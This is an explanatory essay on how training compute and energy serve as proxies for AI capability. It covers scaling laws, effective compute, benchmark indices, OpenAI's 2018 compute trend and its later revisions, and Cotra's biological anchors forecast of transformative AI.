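# Compute and energy as measures of AI capability, and how algorithmic progress weakens them

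## What compute, energy and efficiency measure

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs to build or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations performed per second. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, require a great many operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on what goes into AI, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5 followed by 26 zeros.

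Outsiders rarely see inside an AI company, but they can estimate how many chips it owns, how long it ran them and how much electricity its data centres draw. People therefore use compute and energy as proxies for how capable the resulting systems are, which they care about more but find harder to measure. Forecasters use these proxies to guess when AI will reach a given level of ability, companies use them to plan spending, and lawmakers use them to decide which models regulators should scrutinise.

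Compute and energy both measure inputs, which are several steps removed from useful work. Chips use electricity to do arithmetic, and a training algorithm uses that arithmetic and data to produce a model. The model then does useful work when someone runs it, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each step has its own kind of efficiency. A better chip uses less electricity per FLOP but doesn't change the number of FLOP needed to train a model. A better training method reduces the FLOP needed, and therefore the electricity. Better software for running the trained model changes neither the FLOP nor the electricity used to train it. Energy therefore has every weakness of compute as a measure of capability, and some of its own.

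### From electricity to arithmetic

Chip makers rate their products by peak speed and power draw. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the Nvidia H100, the chip used for Grok 4, a peak of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. A watt is a joule per second, so this equals 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. A joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre.

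No training run reaches the peak, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic that a run turns into useful training. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, times the FLOP that each token requires, divided by the peak FLOP per second. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilisation of 38 to 43% on up to 16,384 H100s, so 40% is a reasonable estimate for a large run on that chip. The figure varies, however. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on the newer B300, and an average of 18% when the warm-up after restarts is included.

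Reported utilisation also depends on which operations are counted and which peak speed is used. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), Google's PaLM model reached 57.8% if the count includes results that the chips discarded to save memory and then recomputed, and 46.2% if it includes only the operations that the model itself requires. Nvidia advertises a peak of 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, but this figure holds only if the chips can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves it, which gives 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Using the advertised peak instead would halve the reported utilisation for the same run.

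With these quantities in hand, compute converts into energy:

energy = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation) × facility overhead

Training compute is measured in FLOP, utilisation is a fraction between 0 and 1, and facility overhead is the ratio of electricity at the data centre's meter to electricity at the chips. At full utilisation, an H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so at 40% utilisation it performs 1.4 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 8.9 × 10^14 joules. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so the chips use about 250 GWh, before facility overhead.

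This estimate assumes that the chip draws its full rated power throughout the run, however little arithmetic it does. That simplification is more accurate than it looks, because when memory limits speed, a chip stays busy moving data while its utilisation drops. Its electricity use therefore does not fall in proportion to the useful work.

Epoch AI estimated from chip-hours that training Grok 4 took roughly 310 GWh. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other hardware such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power. If the run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, those chip-hours imply a utilisation of about 57%, well above what Meta achieved. At 40% utilisation, with Epoch's other factors unchanged, the run would have taken about 450 GWh. Epoch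 AI warns that xAI's public statements are vague, so either the FLOP or the hours may be off. When a developer publishes neither its compute nor its energy, an error of 50% is not unusual.

### From arithmetic to a trained model

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token of a text well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule of thumb for the cost:

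C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute in FLOP is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The computer uses 2 FLOP to multiply by the parameter and add the product to a running sum, then about 4 more to work backwards through the model and find how the parameter should change. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, so its training compute was about 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

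The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, but this was only about 2% of the total in the Beam runs. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token need a bigger correction: N must count only the active parameters. The rule also works better for pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, than for post-training, when reinforcement learning and other methods shape how it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from, and companies publish little about how much compute that takes.

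Training compute conventionally covers only the final training run. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide that Epoch AI updated in July 2026, Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of each company's spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models.

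Success in pre-training is measured by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss from the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the compute (C). It is usually a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, whatever the starting point. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for compute at 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, a cut of about 11%.

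Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, Chinchilla's relatives, and added a floor to the formula, since text is not perfectly predictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Their fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the software had stopped fitting too early. Their corrected version, rounded, is:

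L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

L is the loss and 1.82 is the floor. The middle term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last is the error from having too little data. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers it to about 1.92. The total loss falls by less than 3%, but the part above the floor, which is the only part that can be reduced, falls by a third. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 13.9% to 14.6%.

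*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains why the two laws differ. Kaplan and colleagues studied smaller models, did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and fitted a curve without a floor on the loss. Without those choices, the results roughly agree, with the loss above the floor shrinking in proportion to C^−0.178, where C is training compute.

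Enormous increases in compute therefore produce small but dependable reductions in loss. The scaling law is more dependable for some purposes than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's recommended split of a budget between parameters and data holds up well when the inputs change. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the same law to predict the loss of large runs from small ones, and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Low loss is also not an end in itself, and the formula doesn't predict whether a fall from 1.97 to 1.92 lets a model repair a broken program.

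A scaling law also holds only for one recipe. If researchers find a better architecture or clean up the training data, they reach the same result with fewer FLOP, and the whole curve moves. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter describes the standard bookkeeping for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more FLOP the methods of a reference year would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of 2023, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 terms. The size of the gain is very uncertain. The newsletter's author guesses tenfold a year but would not be surprised by twofold or fiftyfold. The gain also may not be the same at every scale, because, as Epoch AI points out, some improvements save more compute in larger runs. It then differs between a laboratory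 experiment and a frontier model, so a figure for effective compute means little without the scale it applies to.

### From a trained model to useful work

Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to produce its answers. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's response takes about 100 trillion operations, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as about a trillion responses.

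Generating each token takes 2N FLOP, so a company that expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model for longer. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters can reach the same loss if it is trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens. Training it takes some 30% more FLOP, but generating each token takes half as many. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore put the smaller one ahead, even though they predict text equally well.

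Other savings at this step do not show up in training compute. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares two ways of running an audio model named Bagpiper on a single H100. The model produced 53 tokens a second at about 0.1% utilisation when it handled requests one at a time, and 5,695 tokens a second at about 10% utilisation with software that handles many requests together. The starting point was inefficient, so a competent operator should not expect a hundredfold gain, but gains across the industry are also large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks with tools, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying compute capacity had grown 2.6 times.

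Using more compute for inference can also raise capability. Reasoning models get better results by writing out long intermediate steps before they answer. The same trained model can perform well or badly depending on how long its operator lets it work and which tools it has, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

### Why capability is hard to measure

Judging how well compute stands in for capability requires an independent measure of capability, but capability has no natural unit. Researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the scores no longer distinguish them. Hard benchmarks fail to distinguish weaker models. OpenAI's early models GPT and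 GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT.

Developers can also tune a model to the style of a popular benchmark, and it will then score better there than its performance in ordinary use would justify. The score depends on the prompt, the inference compute and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), so two laboratories can honestly report different scores for the same model.

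The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The current version uses 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

In this formula, C now stands for the model's capability rather than compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and e is the constant 2.718. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But raising capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI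 and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, so the index can be used to test whether compute tracks capability. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single recipe, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points on the scale of their paper (which differs from the published ECI). That is about the distance between GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The gain ranges from 0.28 to 0.46 across the individual families, so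 the relationship between compute and capability is loose even when the recipe is fixed within each family.

A single index score can hide differences between skills. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's separate index for software engineering. A deeper dispute is whether the scale is linear. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes it that way, so ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere along it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point comes from the modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ, and that people devise new benchmarks in response to the models they already have. If so, a change of pace in the index, such as the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, could be partly an artefact of the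 tests. This is a good objection to comparing distances on the scale but a much weaker one to ranking models, since GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 however the scale is spaced.

### Four uses of a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they want to know. People use compute and energy as proxies in four ways, and each works under different conditions.

Ranking models from the same date is the least demanding use of compute as a measure of capability. If developers have roughly equal methods at that time, the model trained with more compute should be better, regardless of how much methods have improved since the previous year. Developers' methods are never quite equal, though, so compute can't reliably rank two models trained with similar amounts of it.

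Using compute to track progress over several years requires a correction for efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also became, say, three times as efficient each year, then after five years raw compute would understate growth in effective compute by a factor of 243. A twofold difference in efficiency between two companies can change how they rank, but it is small compared with growth of several thousandfold.

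Forecasting when a capability will arrive also requires knowing how much compute it will take, which nobody has observed. The error from a wrong guess depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the guess is too low by a factor of a thousand, the forecast will be about two and a half years early if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and ten years early if it doubles each year.

Screening means setting a threshold and examining the models above it. The threshold doesn't have to rank models correctly, as long as few dangerous models fall below it and false alarms do little harm. Compute has one advantage for screening, because a developer can calculate 6 × N × D before training begins, when there is no model to test. But algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold less effective, even when all developers benefit equally. If every developer's methods became three times as efficient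 each year, compute would still rank each year's models as well as before. After two years, however, a developer could match a model at the threshold with one-ninth of its FLOP, and the new model would not have to be examined.

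## OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute and the trend since

*AI and compute*, a 2018 OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, contains the best-known early chart of training compute. The chart, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots 15 AI systems by date and training compute. It starts with AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs. Its highest point is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to the post, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months.

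These two figures are consistent. Growth of 300,000-fold is about 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each, and AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero appeared 61 months apart. Moore's law, under which chips double in power every two years, would have given only sevenfold growth. OpenAI has since corrected the post slightly. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and used an 18-month doubling period for Moore's law.

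OpenAI's Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute in two ways. When a paper described the model fully, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, both methods give about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The estimates were meant to be right within a factor of two or three. Even if the first estimate were three times too low and the last three times too high, the doubling time would lengthen only to about 4.1 months.

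The chart does not measure capability. Its systems classify images, translate, recognise speech and play games, and they were not compared on a common test. OpenAI argued that compute per model was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are, and that within many domains "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance". In 2018 this was a plausible conjecture with little systematic evidence.

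The post also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models. OpenAI estimated that training it took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, around one twenty-thousandth of the compute for AlphaGo Zero. In 2020, OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero, a system on the chart, had reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute.

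Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware worth less than ten million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. Carey replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. The trend did slow. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, appeared 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, GPT-3's training run would have used about 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero's. Alex Lyzhov estimated in 2021 that it used 1.5 times as much.

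### Why later estimates differ

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They chose systems that were widely cited, historically important, in notable use or better than their predecessors. They found that training compute doubled about every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, growing by a factor of 4.4 a year, compared with roughly 10 a year in OpenAI's analysis.

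Most of this gap comes from the different periods covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. From then until early 2022, they found 4.5 months. Fitting both periods together gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone. This can happen because the second trend line starts at about one-twentieth of the level where the first ends. Researchers kept publishing notable models with modest compute budgets after 2017, which lowered the later line.

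The choice of models matters as much. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that a separate group of very large models, trained by companies with unusual budgets, split off in late 2015. Compute in that group doubled only every 9.9 months. They picked the group's members by eye, then found a statistical cut-off that matched, and they were not confident that the division was real. OpenAI's 15 systems included models from both groups, and the very large ones came near the end, which made the trend line steeper.

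Epoch AI, which several of the same researchers went on to run, has repeated the analysis with more data. In 2024 it estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year overall, though individual estimates ranged from 3.3 to 9.5. The table gives each trend as both a yearly growth rate and a doubling time.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
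| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | about 11× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 2012–2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems only | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable systems | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
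| Epoch AI | Ten largest at each date, with two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at each date, without them | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models at each date | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

The rate of 9.5 for language models is high because developers started with modest amounts of training compute and raised them to the largest in the field within about three years. After mid-2020, training compute for the leading language models grew at the same rate as in the field overall.

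The table's two AlphaGo systems, AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, show how much a single estimate can matter. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's more recent list of models gives 6.5 × 10^20, less than a hundredth of that, without explaining the difference. The reason may be whether the count includes the simulated games from which the system learned, since these took most of the compute. With the newer figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. But the largest run before 2018 is then Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and measuring from AlexNet to that system gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost exactly OpenAI's rate.

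The more recent trend is better established. Epoch AI checked it by projecting from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023). Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and 5 times a year gives 3 × 10^25, on either side of Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. OpenAI's old rate would have given about 2.8 × 10^26, 14 times that estimate. The check is not fully independent, because the data behind the rates of 4 and 5 times a year included GPT-4. The data available before GPT-3 would have supported a rate anywhere from 3 to 7 times a year.

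Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI updated the estimate in November 2026, basing it on models that were among the five largest when they came out, and puts the total increase at roughly 10,000-fold. Its data do not include compute figures for the leading models of 2026.

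### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Developers have increased training compute by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying faster ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the increase in the number of chips has been the most important of these since 2018. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a Google system trained on 800 chips in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 16,384 in 2024.

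Training compute grows through more chips, longer runs and faster chips. These contributions multiply, so their shares are shares of the logarithm of growth. Epoch AI attributes about 40% to the number of chips among the ten largest models at each date (48% among the five largest) and about a third to longer runs. With the 40% figure, that leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. If these shares held for growth of fivefold a year, the number of chips would grow 1.9 times a year, run length 1.7 times and chip speed 1.5 times (1.9 × 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 5). Utilisation has improved too, by perhaps 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

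The split is approximate. Epoch AI measured training time directly and found that it has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, which would account for only a fifth of fivefold annual growth in compute. More chips and longer runs raise electricity use about in proportion, whereas better chips let compute grow faster than energy use.

Longer training runs cannot keep adding to compute growth indefinitely, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms and will eventually overtake a rival whose run began earlier. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are therefore not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach this length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing fivefold a year.

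### How well compute predicts test scores

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI called compute the best predictor of broad AI capabilities. Researchers can now test that claim against scores from thousands of models, which OpenAI could not do in 2018.

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do no better on it than random guessing, and some do worse because they handle the format incorrectly. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, the increase is about 17 points, with much more scatter.

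The data weaken the case for compute as a measure of capability in two ways. Recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 score higher than older ones with the same training compute. Many of the best models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, are also missing because outsiders have no good estimate of their compute. The missing models are the ones most likely to depart from the trend, since reasoning models gain much of their ability from post-training and inference.

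In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how good a model can become after post-training, given a pre-training compute budget. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results, mostly from a public leaderboard for downloadable models, and tested 2,400 more models themselves. Many of the models share a base model, so they have the same pre-training compute but different post-training.

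For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that should have 98% of models below it at any level of compute:

attainable score = y + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

C is pre-training compute in FLOP. The score starts near y, rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at y + L, while a and b set where the rise occurs and how steep it is. The fit penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below, which pushes the curve up to the upper edge of the data. Using the 98th percentile instead of the maximum keeps a single outlier from determining the curve.

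At 10^24 FLOP, the best scores in the sample are 54% on MATH Level 5, 42% on GPQA and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. A better training recipe that few developers have tried would raise these scores.

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next. On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from its target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict performance, but by less than the smooth curves suggest. An error of two points is large when only 2% of models should exceed the curve, because it can mean that 4% do.

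The curves stayed within two points of their target on GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge), and the reasoning tests BBH and MuSR. They shifted on MATH Level 5 and, less so, on IFEval, where later models beat the old curve too often. Most of these periods lasted only three months, so the tests alone are weak evidence of stability. The additional models, some from as late as March 2026, are stronger evidence. They mostly stayed below the leaderboard curves, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

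Post-training probably explains much of the difference between subjects. On MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the curve before any post-training. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval they fall well short, so better post-training can add more, and C excludes the compute it uses. Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues compared results on a 2025 mathematics competition with results on older problems and found no clear sign of leaks. However, their comparison could not detect leaks of the older problems, because every model in it came out after those problems were public.

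In a separate fit, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This comparison holds the number of parameters fixed, but not the compute. Later models of that size may have trained on many more tokens, so better methods may not explain the whole increase.

### Compute, date and methods rise together

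Any comparison of compute and scores across several years is confounded, because newer models usually have better methods as well as more training compute. If a researcher plots scores against compute alone, gains from better methods will look like gains from compute.

Suppose a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, and methods become three times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate.

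| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^24 | 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9 | 2.25 × 10^26 | 53.5 |

Over two years the score rises by 23.5 points while training compute grows 25-fold, or 1.4 factors of ten. A line through these points has a slope of 16.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. With methods held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the other 6.8 come from better methods. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold a year, which would put the apparent slope between 14 and 21 points.

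The inflated slope forecasts well only while compute keeps growing and methods keep improving at their past rates. If a developer in year 2 trained a model with ten times the compute and the same methods, the line would predict a score of 70.3, but the model would get 63.5. If developers stopped increasing compute for a year, the line would predict no progress, but better methods would still raise the score by 4.8 points.

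Researchers can separate the two effects only if some models break the pattern. Small recent models help because they use new methods but only as much compute as older models. The Llama families that Ho and colleagues compared also help. Comparing models from the same month removes the effect of date, but some confounding remains because a company that can afford more chips can usually afford more researchers.

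## The biological anchors forecast

The scores of existing models give little idea of how much compute a far more capable model would need, so some forecasters have based their estimates on biology. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, or how much it took to produce one, and worked out when computers would match that amount.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, as Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to follow at once. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Both men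 compared computer speed with brain speed and left out the computation needed for training. Moravec had little reason to include it, because few AI programs of his day had a long training phase.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, estimated in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. A model counts as transformative if its copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, and then when cheaper chips, larger budgets and better methods would make it affordable.

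### The anchors

Cotra used six "biological anchors", each a different estimate of the computation needed to make a mind like ours. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the brain estimate as 10^15 operations a second. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so the total is about 10^24 FLOP, only three times the compute of GPT-3. Cotra thought this far too low, because engineers' devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because if so little compute were enough, some models that existed in 2020 should have had a fair chance of being transformative. She settled on a median of about 10^28 FLOP.

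The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over that whole period, this comes to about 10^41 FLOP.

Three more anchors describe an artificial neural network that does as much computation as a brain and has as many parameters as is usual for a network of that power. Its training compute is:

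training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The middle term is the effective horizon length, or how much experience the model needs before it is clear whether a change to it has helped. For a model that predicts the next word, this is clear almost immediately, but for one that runs a company, it might take months. Cotra took the number of examples from machine-learning theory and scaling laws.

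The genome anchor also assumes the processing power of a brain, but it assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years. The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^32 | 15% |
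| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The six anchors' weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six are much too low. Their medians span 13 orders of magnitude. The medium-horizon network is in the middle of the weighted list, and its median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

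### From anchors to a date

For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. If that halving takes 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32).

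Combining these trends with the anchors gave about an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that she had also put the chance at roughly 15% by 2036, and that these numbers were close to her overall view at the time. She then moved her median earlier, to 2040.

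Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, but the efficiency term can matter just as much. If better methods halve the compute required every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of 2^6, or 64, over 15 years. If they halve it every eight months, which is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of a threefold gain a year, it falls by a factor of 2^22.5, or about six million. The two results differ by a factor of about 93,000, nearly as large as the gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

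Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months across six programs released over seven years. She lengthened this to two to three years because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not yet on a transformative task. Such a task might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision and movement. Both reasons are sensible, but they changed the forecast a lot. At 16 months, the compute needed would have fallen about 2,400-fold over 15 years instead of 64-fold. Cotra acknowledged that this part was weak, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

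She also capped the total reduction in compute from better methods. The cap differed for each anchor, because a process as wasteful as evolution should leave more room for improvement than a child's learning, which is already efficient. A cap that has little effect on the forecast when progress is slow can dominate it when progress is fast. For example, progress would reach a thousandfold cap after 25 years if the compute required halved every 2.5 years, but in less than seven years if it halved every eight months. Anyone who corrects the rate therefore also has to reconsider the cap.

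### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thought that no change to the inputs would make the forecast reliable. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. Engineers will use different methods from evolution, so the amount of computation evolution needed is almost no guide to how much they will need.

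Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. The analogy works well against Moravec, who compared the brain's processing speed with a computer's. It has less force against Cotra's three network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, because she based their training requirements partly on the behaviour of real neural networks. However, she still based the networks' size and processing power on the brain.

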